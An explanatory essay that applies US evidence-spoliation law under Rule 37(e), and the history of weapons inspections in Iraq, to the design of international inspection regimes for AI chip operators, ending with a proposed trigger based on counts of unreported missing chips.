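Courts have long dealt with people who lose evidence that might have hurt their case. In US federal lawsuits, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that appeals courts used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough for a judge to tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to whoever lost it. A new version of the rule, in force since December 2015, settled this for electronic records.

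The court starts by asking whether the party had a duty to keep the record, which normally begins when a lawsuit is pending or foreseeable. It then asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and whether anyone can restore or replace it. If another copy exists, the rule provides no penalty. What happens next depends on the party's motive:

| What the court finds | What it may do |
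|---|---|
| The party took reasonable steps | Nothing under this rule |
| The party was careless, and the loss harmed the other side | Take measures no greater than needed to repair the harm |
| The party meant to deprive the other side of the record | Presume that the record was unfavorable, tell the jury it may or must do so, or decide the case against the party |

The law distinguishes sharply between carelessness and intent. In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote that even gross negligence does not justify the most severe measures. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*, describes the rule's aim as a single standard for permanently lost electronic records.

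An AI chip operator that deleted a snapshot while a backup existed would face no penalty under this rule, although the court could still punish the deletion in other ways if, for example, it broke a court order. An inspection regime should probably be stricter, because an operator that tries to delete evidence and fails has still revealed its intentions.

The operator also couldn't simply blame a contractor for missing records. Courts have penalized parties that had a right to records held by someone else and let them disappear, in one case by not paying the storage company. A flood is a better excuse, but a court may ask whether the party knew about the risk of flooding and protected its records.

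Judges can infer intent from behavior. If a party knew of a legal duty to keep records, usually obeyed it, and then failed to keep them in the case that mattered, the court may conclude that the failure was deliberate. A chip operator that can produce every snapshot except the ones an inspector has just requested would fit this description well. A clear retention law would help to show intent, even without a confession.

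Rule 37(e) applies to a usage log, which is an electronic record, but not to the chip that holds it. Older and sometimes harsher law governs the loss of physical objects. In 2001, a federal appeals court threw out a claim against General Motors because the plaintiff had destroyed the car, perhaps only through negligence, and the company could no longer examine it. A court might therefore treat an operator more severely for carelessly crushing a chip than for carelessly deleting its log.

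### Why this is harder between states

A court can question engineers under oath, demand records from the repair company and punish people who lie. It needs these powers because intent is hard to prove. An inspector in a foreign country usually has none of them, and there may be no judge whom both governments accept. A treaty that required proof of intent would therefore let nearly every lost record go unpunished. The test of reasonable steps would work much better in a treaty, because inspectors can check whether the operator reported the failure on time, kept the failed hardware and made backups.

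Governments can badly misread gaps in another country's records, as happened with Iraq. In February 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors there, told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". He warned against concluding that the chemicals existed but said they might, according to the UN transcript.

The US-led invasion began the next month. In June, Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no significant quantities of banned items, although long lists of items were still unaccounted for (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The American-led search after the invasion found old chemical munitions but no active stockpiles.

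The opposite had also happened in Iraq in the 1980s, when the government ran a secret nuclear weapons program while international inspectors were checking its declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald say the program went undetected partly because inspectors relied heavily on routine inspections of such sites. Neither complete nor missing records, then, prove whether a country has a hidden program.

Refusal is easier to interpret than loss, and Shavit counts it as a sign of guilt. But an operator that wants to appear compliant would cooperate and report that the selected chip had failed.

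Governments could agree in advance that a set number of losses triggers a fixed response, such as inspections of every server at the site. Inspectors could then go in without either government having to accuse the other of lying. With daily failure reports and 60 checks a year, two unreported missing chips in one year would be a reasonable trigger. Even at a failure rate of 9%, an honest operator would reach that number by chance only about once in 9,000 years, if a single accident counts as one loss. An operator that used 4,030 chips for a run and hid every one of them selected for a check would reach it within a year about 70% of the time.
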